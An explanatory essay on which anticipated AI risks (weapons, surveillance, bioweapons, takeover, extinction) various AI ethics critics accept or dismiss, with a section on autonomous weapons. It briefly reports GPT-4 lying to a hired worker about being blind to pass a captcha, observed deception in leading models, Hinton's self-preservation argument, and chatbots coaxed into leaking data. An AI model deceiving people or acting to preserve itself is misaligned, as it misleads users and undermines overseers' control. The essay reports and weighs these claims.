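# Which anticipated AI risks AI ethics critics accept and which they reject as science fiction

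## Who the critics are and what they mean by "speculative" and "science fiction"

AI ethics critics are researchers and advocates who study the harm artificial intelligence causes when companies and public institutions use it, such as wrongful arrests, wage theft, and discrimination in housing and health care. They doubt claims that AI itself may gain power over people against their wishes (takeover) or cause human extinction. AI safety researchers, who study catastrophic failures and misuse of advanced AI, including the loss of human control, take those claims seriously. The critics often reply that these fears are speculative or science fiction.

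The critics warn about future harms too, so they must mean more by "speculative" and "science fiction" than that a risk lies in the future. Several of them campaigned against harms that had not happened, or not at the scale they feared, when they first warned about them. What else they mean depends a good deal on the critic.

### The critics

The best-known critics study justice and power. They include Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR); Alex Hanna, its director of research; and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They first ask who built a system, who profits from it and who is accountable for the damage. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, has documented how facial recognition puts people at risk both when it works and when it fails. Deborah Raji and her colleagues reviewed a database of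 AI failures and found that most work on AI, including work on ethics and regulation, assumes that the products function as sold. Bender draws on Buolamwini's and Raji's work in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where she argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that companies and governments use the idea to avoid accountability and centralise power. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, also belongs to this group of critics.

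Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reason more like historians of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they class AI with electricity and the internet, technologies that transform societies, but over decades, because firms, laws and habits change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they expect most of the harm to come from people and organisations using it for their own ends. They don't find this reassuring, and in a later guide on their site of the same name they insisted that their point was not "nothing to see here".

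Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, are sceptical of AI's capabilities. (Margaret Mitchell, discussed below, is a different person.) In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell complained of "magical thinking" about AI and said people overestimate it. She also said that a system with access to someone's bank account could have "catastrophic effects", even if it were only playing a role. Doubting AI's capabilities can make a person more worried about it, because people give important jobs to machines they overrate.

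These critics also disagree with one another. Bender counts Marcus among the people who mistake the brain for a kind of computer. She also takes up the researcher Ali Alkhatib's complaint that Narayanan and Kapoor define AI by its engineering and so miss what it does to the people it is used on.

AI safety researchers worry instead mainly about misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm by someone who deliberately uses an AI system to cause it. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, listed AI-designed bioweapons among the dangers. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the field, explained the core of the argument to Quanta Magazine. He argued that an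 agent clever enough to set itself subgoals will work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it, and so will try to survive although nobody told it to. This argument assumes that the agent is competent and has a goal, but doesn't assume that it is malicious or conscious.

### A paper and two public statements

The critics' most famous text, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), was published before ChatGPT was released. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word, had grown too big. They described such a model as a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data by probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Some of the harms they listed were already measurable. Earlier researchers had estimated that one elaborate training procedure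 emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They also wrote that datasets had become too large for anyone to document and over-represented the views of people with privilege.

Other parts of the critics' founding paper were forecasts. Bender and colleagues warned that extremists could fill recruitment message boards with machine-written posts, so that a potential recruit would feel surrounded by like-minded people. They cited two researchers, Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who had shown that the model GPT-3 could produce such text. They did not cite a group that had done this, and argued instead from the model's capability and the extremists' motive.

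In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest model) for at least six months. The drafters asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. Unexpectedly, the first work listed in its notes is the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, published two years earlier.

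In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, and said they had made them first. They called the rest fearmongering. They wrote that its "hypothetical risks" came from longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future, and that the letter left out the exploitation of workers, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. The critics did not all oppose the letter, since Marcus signed it, according to a report by The Verge that Joe.My.God. reposted.

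On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories that day, including Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bender and Hanna replied that summer in Scientific American with *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wrote that corporate laboratories were steering regulators towards "imaginary scenarios" and away from the discrimination and surveillance that their technology already made possible.

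### "Speculative"

In its mildest sense, "speculative" means that a risk hasn't happened yet. Gebru and colleagues rely on this sense when they contrast hypothetical risks with actual harms. The description is fair, but it is a poor reason to dismiss a risk. The critics also can't apply it consistently, since machine-written extremist recruitment, which they take seriously, was hypothetical in 2021 too.

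More often, critics mean that nobody has good evidence for the risk, which is different from saying that the harm hasn't happened yet. Bender and Hanna argue that outsiders can't reproduce the research behind the extinction warnings, that companies keep the training data secret, and that the tests don't measure what their designers say they measure. Quanta Magazine gives an example of weak evidence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4, stuck on a captcha puzzle, went online, hired a human to solve it and lied to him about being blind. The transcripts show that researchers instructed the model to hire someone, gave it an account and a false name, and prompted it when it got off track. The anecdote is therefore weak evidence of scheming, though the model did make up the vision problem on its own. There is other evidence of deception, and Narayanan and Kapoor,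 who reject the takeover story, accept that researchers have already observed some in leading models.

Some critics also suspect that the feared event may be impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor reserve "speculative" for roughly this kind of risk, where the true probability may be zero and more research could settle the matter. Bender and Hanna go further. They wrote of a "fantasy" of all-powerful machines and said that language models have no understanding and no ability to reason. Claiming that something is impossible requires an argument about minds or machines, while claiming that evidence is missing only requires showing that there is little of it. Claims of impossibility like Bender and Hanna's, which described the systems of 2023, also need to be checked again as the technology changes.

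Finally, a critic may mean that the risk should not guide policy, whether or not it is real. Narayanan is the clearest example. He called the pause letter's questions about machines replacing humanity "nonsense", but he also tweeted that they were "valid long-term concerns" which people had repeatedly used to divert attention from present harms. Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking* quotes both remarks. They can be reconciled if he objected mainly to what the letter would do to policy.

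Narayanan later argued for this position more fully with Kapoor. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have records of many, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. An AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no exact model, so forecasters' numbers are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor say a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They still want governments to fund measures that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

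*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress in AI, disputes this. It rejects the thesis that people can separate out a class of "speculative risk" and give it low priority. The objection has some force, because nobody can call a risk small if nobody can put a number on it. But Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on the burden of proof falling on whoever wants the restriction, not on the risk being small, and the two sides disagree about who should bear that burden.

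### "Science fiction"

Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, has made the science-fiction charge about as fully as anyone. His conference paper *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba 2025), also released as a preprint in February 2026, criticizes both utopian and catastrophic predictions about AI. His main target is existential risk studies, the academic field that examines threats of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In an endnote he exempts "AI safety research", but he uses that term only for work on making present systems reliable, a narrower meaning than most people in this dispute give it. His paper does not separate three accusations that call for different answers.

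One meaning of "science fiction" concerns where the idea of thinking machines comes from. Bender traces it to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* of 1920 and Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s, and says that technologists who talk earnestly about AI take advantage of their audience's memory of such fiction. Grba adds that the borrowing goes both ways, since novelists have inspired generations of engineers. He argues that fiction can supply metaphors but not forecasts, because its writers shape it as drama for a popular audience.

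Still, an idea's origin in science fiction is weak evidence against it. Grba's own history of the idea of runaway machine intelligence includes the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the 1940s, and the wartime codebreaker Jack Good, who gave it its classic form two decades later. Neither was writing fiction. Critics also use fiction to support their own arguments. When Grba objects to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme for AI-run mass surveillance, he calls it a restaging of Orwell's *1984*. The comparison is apt, and its fictional source is no reason to stop worrying about surveillance.

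A more serious accusation is that the story lacks a believable causal chain from existing machines to the feared disaster. Grba's main example is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes how a superintelligent program might plan to take over the world but, Grba says, never explains how it would come to exist. Grba also doesn't see why software built to pursue a fixed goal would develop its own goal of domination. In a related point about Hinton's argument, Melanie Mitchell says that a person sent to fetch coffee does not begin by accumulating all the world's resources.

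Grba overstates his case against Bostrom, whose book has a subtitle beginning with "Paths" and, by Grba's own account, speculates about the pathways to superintelligence. Grba can fairly say that he finds those pathways unsupported. The same goes for Hinton, who offers a chain of steps, one of which Mitchell thinks is false. That is an ordinary scientific disagreement, and the phrase "science fiction" makes it sound more settled than it is. Grba himself finds one of the steps plausible, namely that engineers will irreversibly hand critical tasks to powerful systems that lack adequate controls.

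The critics' last accusation is that the story benefits the people who tell it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said the pause letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Grba makes the charge against AI companies, whose leaders warn of terrible dangers, then suggest that only prominent firms with strong internal controls should be licensed to build the technology. A contributor to The Conversation, who called worries about superintelligence "usually the stuff of science fiction", feared that Canada would rush its AI bill in response to the pause letter and so favour the same few firms. Another alleged motive is publicity. OpenAI told the captcha story in GPT-4's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's training and failures, without mentioning that researchers had prompted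 the model.

Suspicion of companies' commercial motives is reasonable, and a good reason to check their anecdotes against the transcripts. But it can't show that a risk is unreal, because people with something to sell sometimes tell the truth about it. Commercial interest also doesn't predict very well who signed which statements. Meta had AI models to promote too, but its leaders didn't sign the extinction statement.

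Despite his scorn, Grba wants policy to address some future problems as well as present ones. He asks that speculation about the distant future not crowd out "immediate, imminent, and mid-term problems", and the imminent and mid-term ones have not happened yet.

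## What named critics accept, qualify and reject

Most of the critics fear some AI harms that have not happened and dismiss others, and Buolamwini does both in one passage of her book *Unmasking AI* (2023). She argued that AI should stay out of weapons systems because of the danger to life, not because she thought AI posed an existential risk as a "superintelligent agent".

### Three texts from 2023

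In *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, a November 2023 interview for the news site The Markup, Buolamwini told Syed about the kind of weapon she fears. She had seen a video of a four-legged robot with a gun mounted on its back. She pointed out that such machines could carry facial recognition, and asked what happens when one mistakes civilians for combatants. She inferred this risk from the video and from mistakes police had already made with the same software. Detroit officers had wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters, and three years later they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition misidentified her.

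She said that armed robots would be "extremely dangerous" by construction even if they had no racial, gender or age bias, so a manufacturer can't answer her objection by showing that its software makes fewer errors.

Buolamwini also worries about both present and future surveillance. The US Transportation Security Administration planned to make face scans the default at more than 400 airports. She granted that boarding a plane is very different from policing or war, but she expected officials to argue that people who had got used to the scans had accepted them. She urged travellers to opt out for that reason and because the scans discriminate. When she says that AI systems can kill, she often means that they can do so slowly, for example by denying a patient an organ or steering a tenant towards a polluted district.

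Narayanan and Kapoor answered the Future of Life Institute's pause letter in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with the institute that misinformation, safety and the effect on labour were three of the main risks of AI, but objected that in each case the letter had focused on a "speculative, futuristic risk" and ignored a version of the problem that was already hurting people.

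The letter had asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor classed malicious disinformation as speculative, because the hard part is getting propaganda in front of people, not writing it. They said open models capable of writing it had been around for a while and nobody had put them to prominent use. They thought the real harm came from carelessness, because people rely too much on automated systems and language models produce plausible statements whether or not they are true. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them.

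The letter had asked whether people should automate away all the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this fear rested on taking OpenAI's account of GPT-4's exam results at face value. They called it criti-hype, a term the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that repeats a seller's inflated claims. They expected AI to shift power from workers to companies. As examples, they cited companies that had built image generators from artists' work without paying for it, and workers who had earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic material for ChatGPT.

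Finally, they contrast the loss of control of civilisation with security flaws. Users had already got almost every chatbot to reveal confidential details. Once developers connected chatbots to other software, attackers might make them reveal personal data, shut down systems or spread worms across the internet.

Most of that last list was a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor counted it as real because existing models already had the weakness, so the attacks didn't require much more capable models. Existing models could already write propaganda too, but there they relied on a different argument, that propaganda is hard to distribute. At the end of their reply they recommended "Stochastic Parrots", which warns about extremist recruitment boards. Their argument doesn't cover that case, because visitors to such a board have already found the propaganda.

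Narayanan and Kapoor granted that the long term mattered, but they thought a pause would fail. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model could already run on a 2020 laptop, so nobody could contain the technology the way governments contain nuclear material. They preferred product safety and consumer protection rules fitted to each use.

Bender and Hanna conceded less to the other side. Their August 2023 essay in Scientific American, which the magazine later printed as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction", opened with wrongful arrests, a growing "surveillance dragnet", defamation and deepfake pornography. They contrasted these dangers, which they said already exist, with AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". They also described employers who lay people off and then rehire them at lower pay to correct a machine's output, and contractors who do repetitive and often traumatic work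 labelling data so that chatbots will avoid toxic replies.

Even so, Bender and Hanna predicted future harm themselves. They compared machine-written text to a pollution spill and warned that the longer it continued, the harder it would become to find trustworthy sources and to trust them once found. This is a safer forecast than one about extinction because machine-written text was already spreading, though the worst of the predicted damage was still to come. The essay does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous weapons.

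### Who has changed their mind

Bender and Hanna have not changed their view of extinction. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote of a "very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. Their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, published a reply titled *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (Muldowney, 2025). Decca Muldowney, who writes the newsletter with them, told Sanders to stop taking cues from "AI Doomers like Hinton". She also attacked a report from his Senate committee predicting that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Her complaint was that the committee had relied on ChatGPT for the analysis and had not interviewed workers facing displacement. She did not object to worrying about future job losses, and she backed several of the report's remedies, including a 32-hour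 week and a "robot tax".

Two months later some commentators, including Elon Musk, saw the beginnings of a "singularity" in Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents write the posts. The agents had apparently founded a religion. In *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype* (2026), Muldowney, Hanna and Bender mocked the idea that the agents were plotting humanity's downfall. In May 2026 Bender and Hanna devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, to what they called Sanders's "descent into doomerism".

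*Let's Be Evil* (Hanna, Muldowney and Bender, 2026) warns of the "very real dangers" of AI in warfare. It endorses the journalist Naomi Klein's warning that AI in battlefield decisions can have disastrous consequences, and says that the war in Gaza has already shown this. Hanna, Muldowney and Bender object to handing decisions to machines and then treating mistakes as normal. They also criticize Anthropic, whose technology President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using in early 2026. The company had refused the military unrestricted access, citing concerns about mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. They describe Anthropic as close to effective altruists, whom they accuse of obsessing over "the end of the world" instead of asking whom AI is harming now, and cite press reports that the military still used Anthropic's Claude in targeting its attack on Iran.

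Gebru has not changed her position either. She won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, and in an interview that October, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she called claims of existential risk overblown and described what was happening as "regulatory capture". She said Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were selling "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, to avoid liability under existing law. The following month she discussed the same subject with the journalist Gil Duran in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026). Duran asked in his introduction whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power.

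Marcus changed his mind, at least about the odds. In June 2023 the Taipei Times (2023) quoted him as not "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. He worried more about systems that people could not control very well. In May 2025 he still argued on a podcast that AI might cause a catastrophe but would almost certainly not kill everyone, since humans are resourceful, genetically varied and spread across the planet.

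Two months later Marcus put the chance of extinction at about 3 per cent, and explained the increase in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* ("p(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe). Musk's company xAI had just released Grok 4, a chatbot that produced antisemitic invective which the company struggled to stop. Musk had said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. He also hoped to build billions of robots, and the US Defense Department had begun using Grok. Marcus concluded that a reckless and very powerful owner might be enough to cause a disaster if he spread an AI he could not control, even if the AI was not malicious.

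Marcus raised his estimate of the chance of human extinction to three per cent without accepting the usual takeover story, since in his scenario the danger begins with a man. He kept much of his earlier optimism. He thought Musk had almost no chance of getting his billion robots within the decade, said he was still betting on "Team Human", and noted that three per cent was lower than most people in the industry would give.

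Marcus's next major statement sounded like a retreat. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prominent researchers backed him. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety veteran who had long expected gradual progress, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Marcus replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), addressed to the television host who had interviewed Coxon.

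Marcus wrote that he did not believe machines were trying to take over, "at least not at present nor anytime soon", though he expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. He argued that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to destroy humanity and nobody could unplug it, someone would still have to show how it would kill every last person. He had never seen a sophisticated attempt to do so. The best he knew of was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but he found its account of the extinction itself weak. This is compatible with his 3 per cent estimate from 2025, which had no deadline, because his 2026 headline denied only that AI would kill everyone by 2030.

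The same essay shows that Marcus differed from Gebru on the companies' motives. He thought that at least some people at the companies really believed their own warnings. He agreed that the warnings had made the companies richer, because each new one brought in more investment, and he considered the resulting concentration of power highly dangerous. A month later, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported his prediction that AI would cost human lives and his complaint that the White House was leaving infrastructure vulnerable by letting companies police themselves.

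Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, is the hardest of the critics to classify. Torres and Gebru popularised the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies, including longtermism, whose followers look forward to a technological utopia. In the late 2025 Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres called Yudkowsky and Soares's book propaganda for those ideologies. But in the same article Torres agreed with their central prediction, that a superintelligence nobody could control "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default". Torres wrote that people destroy ant colonies to build roads without hating ants, and that an immensely powerful machine could destroy people in the same way.

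Torres disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether superintelligence should ever be built. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers could in principle learn to control a superintelligence, and they want to build one when that is safe. Torres sees no reason to believe this, because a system that keeps rewriting itself would need a guarantee of safety that held through every rewrite. Torres also accuses them of counting technologically altered descendants as "humanity", so that *Homo sapiens* could die out without humanity going extinct by their definition. Torres therefore wants a permanent ban, but does not think anyone is close to building such a system.

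Torres despises longtermism but shares longtermists' fear that a superintelligence could end humanity. Torres had already expressed this fear in a Washington Post essay, which Tangermann described in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*.

### The positions compared

In the table, "qualifies" means a critic accepts the risk only in a weaker form or under some condition. "No statement found" does not mean the critic rejects the risk. Gebru, for instance, worked with Buolamwini on the research that exposed bias in commercial facial recognition, so she is probably concerned about surveillance.

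| Critic | Autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance | Biological misuse | Cyberattack | Takeover | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy Buolamwini | Accepts: Syed, 2023 | Accepts: Syed, 2023 | No statement found | No statement found | Rejects: *Unmasking AI*, 2023 | Rejects: *Unmasking AI*, 2023 |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | No statement found | Accepts: *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 | Qualifies, for misuse in general: *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 | Accepts, for attacks on AI tools: AI Snake Oil, 2023 | Rejects: *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 | Qualifies: *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 |
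| Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | Accepts, for military AI in general: Hanna and colleagues, 2026 | Accepts: Scientific American, 2023 | No statement found | No statement found | Rejects: Muldowney and colleagues, 2026 | Rejects: Scientific American, 2023 |
| Timnit Gebru | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found | Rejects: statement on the pause letter, 2023 | Rejects: Democracy Now!, 2026 |
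| Gary Marcus | Accepts: Marcus, 2025 | No statement found | Qualifies: Marcus, 2025 | Qualifies, for weak infrastructure: Moriarty, 2026 | Rejects for now: Marcus, 2026 | Qualifies: Marcus, 2025 |
| Émile Torres | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found | Qualifies, if anyone builds superintelligence: Truthdig, 2025 | Qualifies, if anyone builds superintelligence: Truthdig, 2025 |

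None of these critics dismisses autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and those who discuss them treat them as serious, though for different reasons. Buolamwini would oppose an armed robot even if it never made a mistake. Marcus objects to unreliability. He fears that armed forces will eventually put language models in command of drones and even nuclear weapons, and hopes that someone will stop them. Bender, Hanna and Buolamwini all describe surveillance as a present harm, and Buolamwini says it is getting worse.

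The critics who discuss biological misuse disagree about it. Marcus takes seriously the risk that people could make biological weapons at home. He thinks they could do a lot of damage before anyone stopped them, but nowhere near enough to cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people will misuse AI but want most defences to be outside the model. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in 2024 that the focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons distracted from military uses of AI already under way.

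Almost all of these critics reject AI takeover, at least for now, but they would need different evidence to reconsider. Bender and Hanna deny that language models understand anything, so a more capable model would not by itself answer their objection. In June 2026 Bender was still publishing advice in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 on how to talk about AI without making it sound human. Gebru's case rests partly on faults in the systems, which engineers could in principle fix. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, so a lasting failure of control would count heavily against their view. Melanie Mitchell disputes one step in the argument for takeover, that a machine given a harmless task would start gathering power to complete it. Marcus and Torres claim the least. Both expect trouble from a superintelligence that nobody controls, though Torres expects far more, and both discount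 takeover for now because no superintelligence exists yet.

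## Autonomous weapons: a future harm that critics accept

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Buolamwini fears armed robots, as do the roboticists, philosophers and human rights lawyers who began campaigning against autonomous weapons in 2009. They could not then point to any case of a machine choosing which person to kill, but they asked governments to ban the weapons.

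### From sensor to attack

An autonomous weapon collects data through sensors, such as cameras, infrared detectors, radar or a receiver tuned to enemy radar signals. Software picks out objects in the data and classifies them. An image classifier scores each object for every category it has learned, and might give a shape on a road 0.91 for "military truck". The weapon then checks the object against a target profile, a description that engineers or operators wrote in advance. The profile might cover any military truck that scores above 0.9 inside a given area during the next half hour. If an object fits, the weapon opens fire, or steers towards it and explodes.

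Whoever sets that threshold is choosing between two kinds of error. With a lower threshold, the weapon misses fewer military trucks but hits more lorries carrying vegetables. The score reflects how closely an object resembles the software's training examples, so the software can misidentify an unfamiliar object and still give it a high score.

In 2012, Human Rights Watch distinguished three levels of human involvement in a weapon's attacks. A human "in the loop" approves each attack, a human "on the loop" watches and can call the weapon off, and a human "out of the loop" can do neither. Someone who is watching has little chance of stopping a weapon that acts within a second or two. When nobody approves individual attacks, the person who launches the weapon doesn't know exactly whom or what it will hit.

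Software that only recommends targets performs many of the same steps as an autonomous weapon but stops before the attack. It might list buildings or people, which an officer approves and an ordinary aircraft then bombs. Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain. *What is the kill chain*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, divides it into finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing a weapon, attacking and assessing the result. Retired US Air Force general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction was between AI that supports this chain and AI that controls it. Much of the recent argument is about whether that distinction holds in practice.

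### What existed when the campaign began

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. They held that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people. At the time, pilots flew the armed drones over Afghanistan by remote control. A few other weapons did attack on their own. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, could detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a human order, and Israel's Harpy drone circled over an area until it picked up a radar signal, then dived on the source. But missiles and radars are much easier to recognise than an enemy fighter in a crowd.

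Sharkey told New Scientist that year that he had lost his faith in artificial intelligence, and he feared robot soldiers because they would be stupid.

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It acknowledged that these weapons did not yet exist, and cited experts who thought armies might have them within 20 to 30 years. The nearest thing was a sentry robot on South Korea's border with the North, which could detect a person but, according to officials, needed a human order to fire. There was a precedent for a ban in advance, since in 1995 governments had prohibited lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely in battle. Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Defense Department issued a directive on autonomous weapons that required "appropriate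 levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not ban them.

In July 2015, many prominent AI researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that described autonomous weapons as "years, not decades" away. They expected the weapons to be cheap, mass-produced, and suited to assassination and to killing members of one ethnic group. No such killing had yet been confirmed. Gebru and colleagues described the same institute's 2023 letter on pausing AI as fearmongering.

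The campaigners accepted the risk while acknowledging that it had not yet materialised. They based their prediction on existing technology, namely armed drones, sensors and image classifiers. These still had to be combined and made to work well enough for an army to use. *Losing Humanity* allowed decades for this, so it did not treat the remaining work as minor.

Some AI ethics critics joined the cause by opposing Google's contract with the Pentagon for Project Maven, a programme set up in 2017 to recognise objects in drone footage. Google employees protested, including Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, and members of Sharkey's committee helped write a letter supporting them. Google pulled out in 2018, and the data company Palantir took over.

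### The critics' arguments

The argument closest to the critics' other work is that autonomous weapons will misidentify people, and will do so more often for some groups than others. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but were no higher than 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. It is reasonable to expect similar disparities in weapons, because training data are likely to be poorest for the people and places an army knows least, although finding a fighter from the air is a different task and armies don't publish comparable error rates.

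Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly answer for a killing by an autonomous weapon, because neither the programmer nor the officer who launched it chose the victim, and punishing the machine would be pointless. A common reply is that an officer who releases a weapon whose behaviour he can't predict is responsible for releasing it. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, takes something like this view. Interviewed in August 2026 for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she said accountability should always lie with the designers and with the people who choose to deploy a system. She thinks institutions use AI to "launder accountability", as an excuse for not looking for the person responsible.

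Asaro's objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. He argued that a person should consider whether there is good reason to take a life before doing so, and that a machine matching a body to a profile does not consider this. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that has led the campaign since 2013, uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for a related idea, the loss of human value when technology reduces people to data. Sceptics point out that an artillery shell doesn't consider its victims either. Asaro can answer that the gunner might have. Testing the software cannot settle whether that matters to the person killed, because it is a moral question.

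The campaigners also fear that governments will go to war more readily if machines do the fighting. The 2015 letter conceded that replacing soldiers with machines reduces casualties for the side that owns them, but objected that fewer casualties also lower the threshold for going to battle. Critics of remote-controlled drones had already made this argument. Better technology makes the problem worse, because governments are more tempted to use weapons that work.

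The last argument is about speed. Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer warned in 2017 that two opposing systems might react to each other faster than any human could follow, and turn a false alarm into a war. This would require only two programs following their instructions, not a machine with a will of its own. They compared the risk to financial markets. In May 2010 automated trading helped cut the value of American shares by hundreds of billions of dollars within minutes, before prices recovered. Exchanges can limit such damage by suspending trading and cancelling the worst trades, but a missile strike is irreversible. Escalation is still the most speculative of the campaign's arguments, in the ordinary sense of the word, because no war has started this way as far as anyone knows.

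### Could machines fight more lawfully than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought autonomous weapons might save civilian lives. He compared robots with how soldiers actually behave. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

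Arkin argued that a robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can approach a suspect even if it might be destroyed. It feels no fear or desire for revenge, and it can combine information from more sensors than a frightened soldier can. It might also record what the humans beside it do, which could discourage crimes.

Arkin designed software for this purpose, the "ethical governor", which sits between the targeting system and the weapon. It checks each proposed attack against constraints drawn from the laws of war and the orders for that mission, and blocks any attack that violates them. In a simulated case based on a real event in Afghanistan, the governor blocks an attack on a gathering of fighters because they are standing in a cemetery. Arkin supported a moratorium until robots were good enough, but opposed a permanent ban because it would rule out the benefit.

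Sharkey replied that following the laws of war requires judgments nobody knows how to program. The law defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, so civilians have no fixed appearance that a camera could detect. A farmer may carry a rifle, and the software may not recognise a fighter's attempt to surrender. Commanders must also weigh an attack's expected harm to civilians against its military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Arkin's cemetery was an easy case because someone could mark it on a map. The governor also depends on a classifier, and if the classifier labels a funeral party as fighters in an open field, the governor has no basis for blocking an attack.

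*Losing Humanity* added that emotions sometimes restrain soldiers. Troops have refused to fire on crowds of their countrymen, but a dictator with robots would not need the troops' cooperation.

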